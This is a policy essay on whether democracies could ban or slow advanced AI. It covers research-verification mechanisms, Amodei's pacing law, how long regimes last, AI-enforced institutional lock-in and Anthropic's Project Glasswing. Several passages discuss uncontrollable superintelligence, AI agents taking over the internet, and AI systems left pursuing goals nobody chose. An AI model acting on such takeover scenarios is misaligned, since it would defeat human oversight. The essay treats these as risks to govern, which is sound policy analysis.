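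In the United States, the rules on teaching and publishing would quickly be challenged in court. The *Progressive* case never settled whether the government can make privately discovered knowledge secret, and Judge Patel ruled in the encryption dispute that source code is speech. A technical body would decide which research to prohibit, and its director could change the prohibitions immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. This flexibility suits a fast-moving field, but it would leave scientists uncertain about which research was legal.

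### Watching the researchers

Checking that people have stopped researching something is harder than counting chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for finding or preventing secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how people use known chips, and three for preventing the creation or spread of dangerous models, methods and data.

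Democracies already use some of these mechanisms in other fields.

| Mechanism | Closest precedent | Do democracies already do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects | Yes |
| Full-time inspectors inside AI companies | US nuclear power plants have had them since 1978 | Yes |
| Signed statements that no banned work is under way | US executives certify their companies' accounts | Yes |
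| Registration of research plans | Medical trials | Yes, to protect patients |
| Lie-detector tests | CIA and NSA staff | Only for people who chose secret work |
| Review before publication | Nuclear weapons secrets | Yes, but US courts have not settled whether it is constitutional for private research |
| Outside inspectors overseeing software that monitors researchers' work computers | Employers monitor their own staff | No |
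| Software that reads everything people ask AI systems, with proof for inspectors | AI companies screen their own services | No |
| Chips that run only approved models | Copy protection for films and music | No |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. Both have plenty of precedent. For declared organisations, he thinks automated methods would be most useful, such as software that reviews a company's code and reports only possible violations. These methods are newer and less tested. He also warns that bad actors could use some of the mechanisms for political repression.

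How intrusive the ban would be depends heavily on how many people inspectors have to watch. Scher and colleagues estimated that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions know the basics. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of 50,000 researchers, 50 innocent people would need a hearing, which ordinary courts could manage. At the same error rate, a system covering 20 million people would wrongly flag 20,000.

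Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even with some violations, such a ban could delay advanced AI for a long time. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the 4.2 years in the earlier calculation would become 42 years at 10 per cent and 420 years at 1 per cent. However, research usually has diminishing returns, so progress may slow less than effort falls. If progress slowed only with the square root of effort, the 4.2 years would become 13 to 42 years. These estimates are much more encouraging than Merkle's claim that a ban with any violations is useless, though such a ban would still not prevent advanced AI permanently.

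But much of the remaining research might be impossible to detect. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half of them needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, half the amount the treaty would leave unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important innovations show their full benefit only at large scale. A small group could therefore keep inventing methods but struggle to find out which ones worked well.

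These estimates also assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do much of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need computers but few or no experts, so a watch list of experts would be much less useful. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But AI systems usually work on what people ask them to do, so software looking for forbidden research would have to read those people's requests. If it covered a billion users and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, that would be a million people. Even without wearable cameras, this is where a ban on AI research would come closest to Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

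Governments could instead try to prevent anyone from building models that are good at AI research. Scher mentions the possibility of limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. That would protect privacy much better, but future models would be much less capable programming assistants.

### The argument over pacing

In 2026 the political debate moved towards slowing AI down, but not towards banning it. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the policies safety advocates had backed so far, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, were not enough but had felt like all that was possible (Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to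 pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter now has 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories want governments to be able to slow AI down, but they do not yet ask anyone to do so.

In September, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI went further and called for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

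*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and give resident evaluators much the same access as employees. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Over four generations of models, these waits would add eight to twelve months. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining its export controls.

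Under this plan, each new capability would still arrive, but later. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are enormous, and that it can be built safely. His company sells the technology, so he also has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Scher and colleagues disagree with him mainly about safety. They think nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so reaching it more slowly would still end in disaster. They also think leaders should stop development well before the danger is obvious, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

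Amodei's plan would require little of democratic institutions beyond inspecting and licensing a few large companies. One reasonable objection is that it could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. A compulsory waiting period, for example, might protect whichever company was already ahead. Leaders of rival companies supported the September call, which is some evidence that it wasn't a trick by Anthropic, but they too run large companies that could afford to comply. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

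Federal legislation has largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Some states already have laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. A similar New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law prevents anyone from developing AI, but both would give a future licensing authority some of the information it would need.

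Chip export controls are the closest existing policy to non-proliferation. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened the rules in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Smuggling has also weakened the controls. American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

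These controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China, whereas the proposed treaty depends on China's participation and would normally allow members to sell each other AI chips. Easier access to American chips would give China a real incentive to join, but American politicians who support the current controls would probably object.

China's position is uncertain. Both China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Amodei also notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These shared worries make talks more plausible, but neither the declaration nor a hotline commits China to accepting American inspectors in its data centres.

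### Why a democratic ban might work

A small number of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from manufacturing lines that probably only two or three of its plants can run. These plants depend on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Two or three firms, mainly in South Korea and the United States, dominate production of the special memory that AI chips use. China has a growing chip industry, but it is still behind.

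All the foreign suppliers that China would most like to use are in democracies, which could require licences for their products under ordinary law. In this respect AI chips are easier to control than nuclear weapons, since uranium ore occurs in many countries and most states could build a basic centrifuge. Owners also tend to replace AI chips every few years, so cutting off the supply would gradually weaken a country that had stockpiled them. This effect would be smaller under a treaty that stopped chips from improving, because owners would have less reason to replace old ones.

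Large data centres are easy to see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find clusters of around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The people most important to advanced AI development work for a few well-known companies, and most of them would probably obey the law. If the first stage covered only chips and data centres, the police would not need to search homes. A legislature could write the numerical limits into a statute, companies could challenge decisions in court, and a later government could repeal the law. The public could keep using existing chatbots.

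Scher and colleagues also argue that the ban would be better for democracy than the alternative, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument against the view that doing nothing is the liberal option. But it compares a ban with an almost unregulated race. Public oversight of the kind Amodei proposes might also reduce the concentration of power, though it would not remove the risk.

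### Why it might not last or stay limited

A ban on advanced AI can stay narrow only while training takes many chips. As training methods improved and needed fewer chips, the treaty's success would come to depend on its research ban, which is much harder to verify than its limits on chips.

Past attempts at control are also discouraging. Bans on machinery and encryption failed when many people wanted the product and specialists did not agree that it should be banned. Demand for AI is stronger than demand for either of those was, and AI specialists are divided. The treaty would reduce the problem by letting people keep existing models, which are a fairly good substitute for better ones. But an existing model would be a poor substitute for a new one that could help to cure a relative's cancer.

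A ban might also widen without anyone intending to abuse it. Scher and colleagues already say that the 16-chip limit might have to fall to eight and that the research ban might have to cover other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain. Each extension would close a real gap. Officials would have good reason to keep extending the ban, because refusing could make them responsible for a catastrophe, while extending it unnecessarily would mostly inconvenience researchers.

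Timing is probably the biggest problem. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that leaders who waited until models could do this would have to control how people used AI as well as how companies trained it. Less than a year later, the employees' letter stated that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". A ban in 2025 might have needed to monitor only data centres and a few thousand experts, but one that starts after AI research is automated would also have to monitor how people use existing models, including any capable open-weight models on their own computers.

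Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to do so. They accept that the treaty might fail. World leaders might then have to choose between the risk that a secret project would succeed and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

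## How long any regime can keep a prohibition

A treaty with no expiry date can still end, and so can the governments that enforce it. A ban fails if a legislature repeals it, if the enforcing government collapses or if somebody successfully evades it. If the combined chance *h* of these failures is the same every year, the ban's chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of lasting 10 years | A century | A millennium |
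|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A worldwide ban may depend on several governments. If ten countries must all keep enforcing it, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of stopping in a given year, the ban has about a 1 per cent chance of failing that year.

A prohibition that faces the same risk of ending every year, however small, has no chance of lasting for ever. The chance is positive only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent and each year's risk is a hundredth smaller than the last. The risks then add up to 1, and the ban has a 37 per cent chance of lasting for ever. A risk of 1/(100 + *t*) in year *t* also starts at about 1 per cent, but it falls too slowly for the sum to stay finite. The chance of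 lasting *T* years is then 100/(100 + *T*), which is 50 per cent after a century, 9 per cent after a millennium, and approaches zero as *T* grows.

The risk might shrink if people found a good substitute for the banned technology, or if the last people with the necessary skills died. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* adds a more speculative way this could happen. New inventions have often upset existing powers, and this would stop if humanity reached "technological maturity", the point at which it had invented every major technology.

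Until then, falling costs raise the risk. If it started at 0.1 per cent a year and doubled every ten years as more groups could afford the work, the ban would have a little under a two-thirds chance of lasting fifty years and less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a century.

### Lifespans of governments

Most dictatorships do not last long. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They counted a regime as continuing after a change of leader if the same kind of people still chose leaders and policies. The median regime lasted 14 years, and the median for military and personalist regimes was 8 years. About 13 per cent of military regimes failed each year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies. Even at the monarchies' rate, a regime would have a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century.

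Rich countries with a long history of democracy do much better, as Treisman (2021) found in *Is democracy in danger?* A model described by Good Authority, a political science website, put the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States at almost 1 in 25 at its nineteenth-century peak and below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. If the yearly risk stayed at 1 in 3,000, American democracy would have a 97 per cent chance of lasting another century.

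There is some reason to doubt that figure. The same model estimated the risk in Weimar Germany in 1932 at 78 times the American level, which is still less than 3 per cent, and Hitler took power the next January. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. This is a smaller change than the breakdown the model predicts, and according to *Why Democracies Survive*, democracies that deteriorate have more often survived than collapsed. But it would be surprising in a country with almost no risk of breakdown. Most other democracies are young, as Our World in Data's *In most countries, democracy is a recent achievement* points out, so a worldwide ban could not rely only on old and stable ones.

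Coups have become rarer. In the Freedom House ratings that Treisman studied, which begin in 1972, elected leaders were responsible for 76 per cent of the cases in which a country lost its "free" rating. Such a leader would already control any surveillance system built to enforce a prohibition.

The yearly risk may not be constant either. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that the risk of collapse in premodern states rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Their sample covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found that in many countries the risk was high at first, then low, then high again. A ban that has survived its first fifty years may therefore not be getting safer.

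### Policies under new leaders

A government can last for centuries and still reverse its policies. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed American federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003 and found, in *After Enactment* (2010), that a programme was more likely to end if the party balance in Congress had shifted since its creation. Some policies change with almost every change of party. In 1984 Ronald Reagan barred American aid to foreign groups that promote abortion, and since then every president who succeeded one from the other party has reversed the predecessor's rule.

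A democracy would have to reverse policy very readily to be worse than a dictatorship at keeping a long-term ban. The risk of reversal at elections is nonetheless the usual argument for giving such a ban to a dictatorship. Suppose a dictatorship never abandons the ban while in power, and its successor always does. If the dictatorship's yearly risk of collapse matches the median lifespan of 14 years, the ban has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a century. A stable democracy with elections every four years would do as badly only if it had an 18 per cent chance of dropping the ban at each one. To do as badly as a monarchy, it would need a chance of about 8 per cent.

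A new regime sometimes keeps its predecessor's commitments. Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under the Shah and stayed in it after the 1979 revolution. Still, dictatorships have trouble replacing leaders, a problem that elections largely solve. According to Geddes and colleagues, about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies after 1945 also ended the regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found that a dictator's death in office is most dangerous to the regime if he had concentrated power in his own hands. Rivals then have no accepted way to settle who comes next, and the winner may need to abandon unpopular policies to gain support.

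Any government can also lose technical knowledge. When the United States began refurbishing some of its nuclear warheads in the 2000s, it no longer knew how to make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. Officials had kept few records, and nearly everyone who had made it had retired or left. Inspectors could lose their skills in the same way, especially if they rarely found violations. A successful ban also prevents the disasters that would remind people why it exists, so later officials may question why they are paying for it.

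### Could a dictatorship become permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan addressed this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote about totalitarian governments, such as those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, which try to change how people live and think as well as stay in power.

None of the three systems lasted very long, but Caplan thinks they could have. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become private in practice. Both governments were secure while millions starved, and they reformed when conditions were comparatively good, so economic failure does not explain the timing of the reforms.

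Caplan argues that senior officials lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it learns nothing from other countries and eventually falls dangerously far behind them. A totalitarian world government would not have this dilemma, because it could stagnate safely and its officials would have no better society to compare it with.

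Technology could help a regime with succession. Caplan worried about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep secret doubters out of the party, and about medicine that could stop a dictator from ageing. He was less worried about surveillance of the public, which he expected to add little because totalitarian regimes already controlled the public well enough and the real danger came from doubters inside the party. A system like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon might be an exception if the rulers used it to watch officials.

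Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He concluded that people who want to unite the world against some catastrophe should consider whether unification is the greater threat. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system does. Caplan replied that if such a government became totalitarian, no free country would be left as a safety valve.

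Caplan admits that his numbers are guesses, and the historical evidence is thin. He treats the collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. Ending old age would also help only an unusually secure dictator. In one of the data sets that Geddes and colleagues use, autocratic leaders last about seven years on average before being removed, and an ageless dictator with even a 2 per cent yearly risk of removal would probably be gone within 35 years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. Each of these is difficult, and a regime with no foreign rivals left would still face ambitious generals.

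### Institutions run by AI

A regime would depend less on its generals if its soldiers were machines. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, could remove most of the usual causes of regime decay.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution run by AI systems and backed by overwhelming economic and military power could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Its founders would record what they wanted in far more detail than a constitution allows, for example by creating an AI system that judges new cases as they would. Computers can copy such a system exactly, so it could give the same answers a thousand years later. Other AI systems would do the work of officials, police and soldiers. If one of them seemed to be drifting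 from its purpose, the others could check it against the stored original and reset it. No outsider could overthrow the institution, because of its economic and military power.

Simple arithmetic makes the storage part believable. Suppose an archive keeps ten copies in different places, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of damage every year, and machines replace damaged copies annually. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−20</sup>, and the chance of this happening within a million years is about 10<sup>−14</sup>.

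But the copies may not fail independently. Identical AI systems share the same flaws, and one mistaken order or successful hack could affect them all. Extra copies would not reduce this risk. If it were one in a million each year, the institution would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. That is still a very long time, so this objection counts against "for ever" more than against the main claim.

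A more basic objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue the goals of an institution's founders. An institution built before this problem is solved might permanently preserve goals that nobody chose. To prevent all change in its values, it might also have to forbid some kinds of reasoning, including philosophy, that could lead its AI systems to new conclusions. This might slow its technological progress, although an institution with no rivals could tolerate that. If there were several rival institutions, it is much less clear that any of them would last.

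Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that such lock-in is possible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* goes further and says that events with extremely long-lasting effects, such as the creation of AGI-enforced institutions, are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will start in the next ten years.

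To make a ban on advanced AI permanent in this way, the enforcers would need AGI themselves. They could therefore keep it from spreading but could not relinquish it, and everyone else would have to trust whoever controlled the enforcing system.

### Comparing two disasters

A prohibition may lower the risk of a catastrophe while its enforcement system raises the risk of permanent tyranny. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance of catastrophe without the prohibition and with it, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> the corresponding chances of permanent tyranny. If *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be and *Y* how bad the tyranny would be, the prohibition reduces the expected loss when

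(*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *C* > (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>) × *Y*

This leaves out ordinary costs, such as medicines that nobody invents. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Example | Catastrophe risk removed | Tyranny risk added | Badness of tyranny (catastrophe = 1) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and inspections | 5 points | 0.1 points | 1 | In favour |
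| Worldwide surveillance | 10 points | 4 points | 1 | In favour |
| The same, but tyranny is worse | 10 points | 4 points | 3 | Against |
| The same, but the ban has only a 37% chance of lasting | 3.7 points | 4 points | 1 | Against |

In the last row, the catastrophe risk returns in full if the ban fails, but the surveillance system has already added its own risk.

How permanent tyranny compares with a catastrophe depends heavily on whether people could recover from the catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, from which civilisation would probably recover. Someone who cares about the distant future could reasonably think permanent tyranny many times worse than that. If the catastrophe is extinction, the two are much closer. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours cites, classes both extinction and an unrecoverable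 dystopia as existential catastrophes, while Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

By Caplan's figures, going from today's number of countries to a single one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If tyranny and catastrophe were equally bad, a ban that needed a world government would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least that much to be justified. A reader who shares Bostrom's view of democratic world government would accept a much smaller reduction.

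A prohibition could even make tyranny less likely overall, by preventing events that might lead to it. A country that had just lost several cities might accept emergency rule and never recover its freedom, and a small group that won a race to build superintelligence might rule everybody else.

The inputs are too uncertain for the comparison to settle whether prevention in general is worthwhile, but it is more useful for judging one measure at a time. Suppose licensing removes 5 points of catastrophe risk and adds 0.1 points of tyranny risk, and universal surveillance would then remove another 2 points and add 3. If catastrophe and tyranny are equally bad, the whole package is worthwhile, because it removes 7 points of risk and adds 3.1. But the surveillance adds more risk than it removes, so a government would do better to adopt only the licensing.

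### Binding future voters

A democracy that wants a ban to last has to persuade or constrain future voters. Treaties constrain them a little, because a government that leaves one angers its partners and may lose what it gained by joining. But most treaties let members leave.

Constitutional rules are harder to change, though still not permanent. The United States banned the production and sale of alcoholic drinks by constitutional amendment. Repealing an amendment takes the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who helped write the amendment, said that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The ban was repealed three years later, less than fourteen years after it took effect.

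Austria has had more success prohibiting a dual-use technology. In 1978, 50.5 per cent of voters rejected opening the country's first nuclear power station, which was already built, and parliament banned nuclear power. In 1999 it put the ban into a constitutional law that also forbids nuclear weapons. The ban has outlasted many changes of government without any surveillance of the public. Austria has plenty of hydroelectric power and can import electricity, so keeping the ban has been fairly cheap.

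Another approach is to ask successors to decide again rather than try to bind them. Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws to expire after nineteen years because he thought the dead had no right to govern the living. Renewal can become a habit. Congress repeatedly extended a surveillance power, created after the attacks of September 2001, that the NSA used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. But the expiry dates also forced Congress to reconsider the power. In 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, Congress banned the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the power lapse.

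A policy that needs regular renewal can still last for centuries. Since 1689, it has been illegal to keep an army in peacetime in England, and later Britain, without parliament's consent. For most of that time, parliament passed an act to continue the army nearly every year, and it now passes one every five years.

A prohibition that must be renewed can lapse at each vote. If parliament votes every five years and has a 99 per cent chance of renewing the ban each time, the ban has an 82 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the chance of each renewal is 95 per cent, that falls to 36 per cent. One lapse could be enough for somebody to develop the technology, and a later parliament could not reverse that.

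A legislature can avoid much of this problem by keeping the ban in force until it is repealed, but letting powers to search, monitor and keep secrets expire unless officials show that they still need them. If legislators could not agree to renew these powers, the country would lose some of its ability to detect violations, but the technology would remain illegal. This works best when officials enforce the ban mainly through licences and inspections. If only universal surveillance can enforce the ban, letting the surveillance lapse would in practice end the ban too.

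## Delay and resilience instead of indefinite prevention

A prohibition that eventually fails may still be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. Several writers on AI think governments should plan for that failure from the start by slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities for a limited period while they make society better able to withstand misuse.

### Adaptation buffers

Open-weight models take some months to match the hacking ability of the best closed models. Toner calls this kind of gap, between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, defenders know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do.

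She suggests two ways to lengthen it. One is limited non-proliferation, such as keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. The other is better forecasting. AI companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. If the results suggest that the next model will be dangerous, defenders can start work before it exists.

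Suppose a capability spreads six months after it first appears, and a defence against it takes 18 months to build. If work on the defence starts when the capability appears, society is exposed for a year. If each month of exposure carries a 5 per cent chance of a successful attack, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46 per cent. Delaying the spread by another six months cuts this to 26 per cent. Also forecasting the capability six months ahead removes the exposure, because work on the defence can start early enough to finish before the capability spreads.

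Toner suggests using the buffer to help operators of power grids and other vital systems rework their security, build the newest AI into widely used security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she mentions screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of work needed.

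She also accepts that the strategy may fail. If AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances". A new technique might also suddenly improve models that everyone already has, leaving no buffer. Her argument covers only misuse. People have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore does not answer Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty mainly because they think nobody could control a superintelligence.

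Toner finds that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two. Her own position is similar, and such a delay requires far less control than an indefinite ban.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a more general framework that separates controlling which AI capabilities exist and spread from adapting to those that do spread. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from building sea walls. Bernardi and colleagues expect controls to become less practical as costs fall. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, for example, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that.

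In their framework, someone uses an AI system dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can intervene before each step.

| Intervention | Purpose | Theft of company secrets through fake emails | Cyberattack on vital services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the harmful use harder or riskier | Keep staff contact details private | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers |
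| Defence | Stop the use from causing harm | Train staff to recognise fake emails | Use AI to find and repair software flaws |
| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Keep false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and practise restarting the grid |

The benefits of avoidance, defence and remedies multiply. Suppose there would otherwise be 100 attacks a year. If avoidance prevents 80 of them and defence stops 90 per cent of the rest, two succeed. If remedies then halve the damage from each, total damage falls by 99 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of attack, since a country could cope with two blackouts a year but not with two engineered pandemics.

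Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. This can be slow, as it was with smoking, where governments took decades to act after people widely understood its effects. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and some of the damage could be irreversible. They therefore also recommend staged release, in which a company gradually gives more people access to a new model.

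### Why relying on one bottleneck is risky

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that non-proliferation can make society less safe. They call this approach brittle because it can fail all at once, for example if somebody leaks a model's weights. They also argue that restricting AI to a few companies would leave many products dependent on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all. Similarly, in the 2000s, self-copying programs called worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows, which ran on most of the world's computers.

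In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that a single discovery could make training much cheaper and defeat the policy. The damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences in the meantime.

Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, but governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, released fixes faster and paid people who reported flaws. Defenders also adopted tools that could have helped attackers, such as fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone can download them, but they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can test them more thoroughly.

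Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could bring down major websites. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because society could survive those attacks and learn from them. Elsewhere they argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new technology. They point out that defenders often have to wait for this adoption, while attackers do not. A hospital has to buy new security software, test it and train its staff, so slow adoption is a reason to worry about the hospital's safety.

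The brittleness argument is a good reason not to rely on access controls alone, but a weak reason to abandon them. If access controls have a 20 per cent chance of failing, and all other defences together have an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply is that governments may not both restrict access and build resilience, because restricting a few companies takes one executive decision, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. They accept that restrictions may help in the short run.

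### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 created something close to an adaptation buffer. On 7 April the company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use and expected similar capabilities to spread soon, according to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times.

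The partners found flaws quickly. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older model had helped it find in an earlier version. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes.

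Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, was harder to fix. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, some of them unchecked, to maintainers, who had repaired 629, or about 12 per cent.

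The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 repairs. It also found that attackers had used just two of the 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). The lower count covers only flaws that Anthropic's public ledger lists as fixed (the German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026)), while the higher count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. Neither includes partners' repairs to their own software, which outsiders cannot see. Attackers may have ignored the other flaws because they were useless or because defenders fixed them in time, so the low number used is hard to interpret. The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details (Schneier (2026),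 in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

Repairing only some of a program's flaws may achieve little. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. Repairing half of them leaves that chance above 99 per cent, and repairing 95 still leaves it at 41 per cent. Real attackers often need to combine several flaws, which helps defenders. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study a published repair to learn what the flaw was.

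The buffer was short, as the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos about three weeks after the launch, and Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company, though the simulated network had no active defences. OpenAI could at least monitor its users and block some requests.

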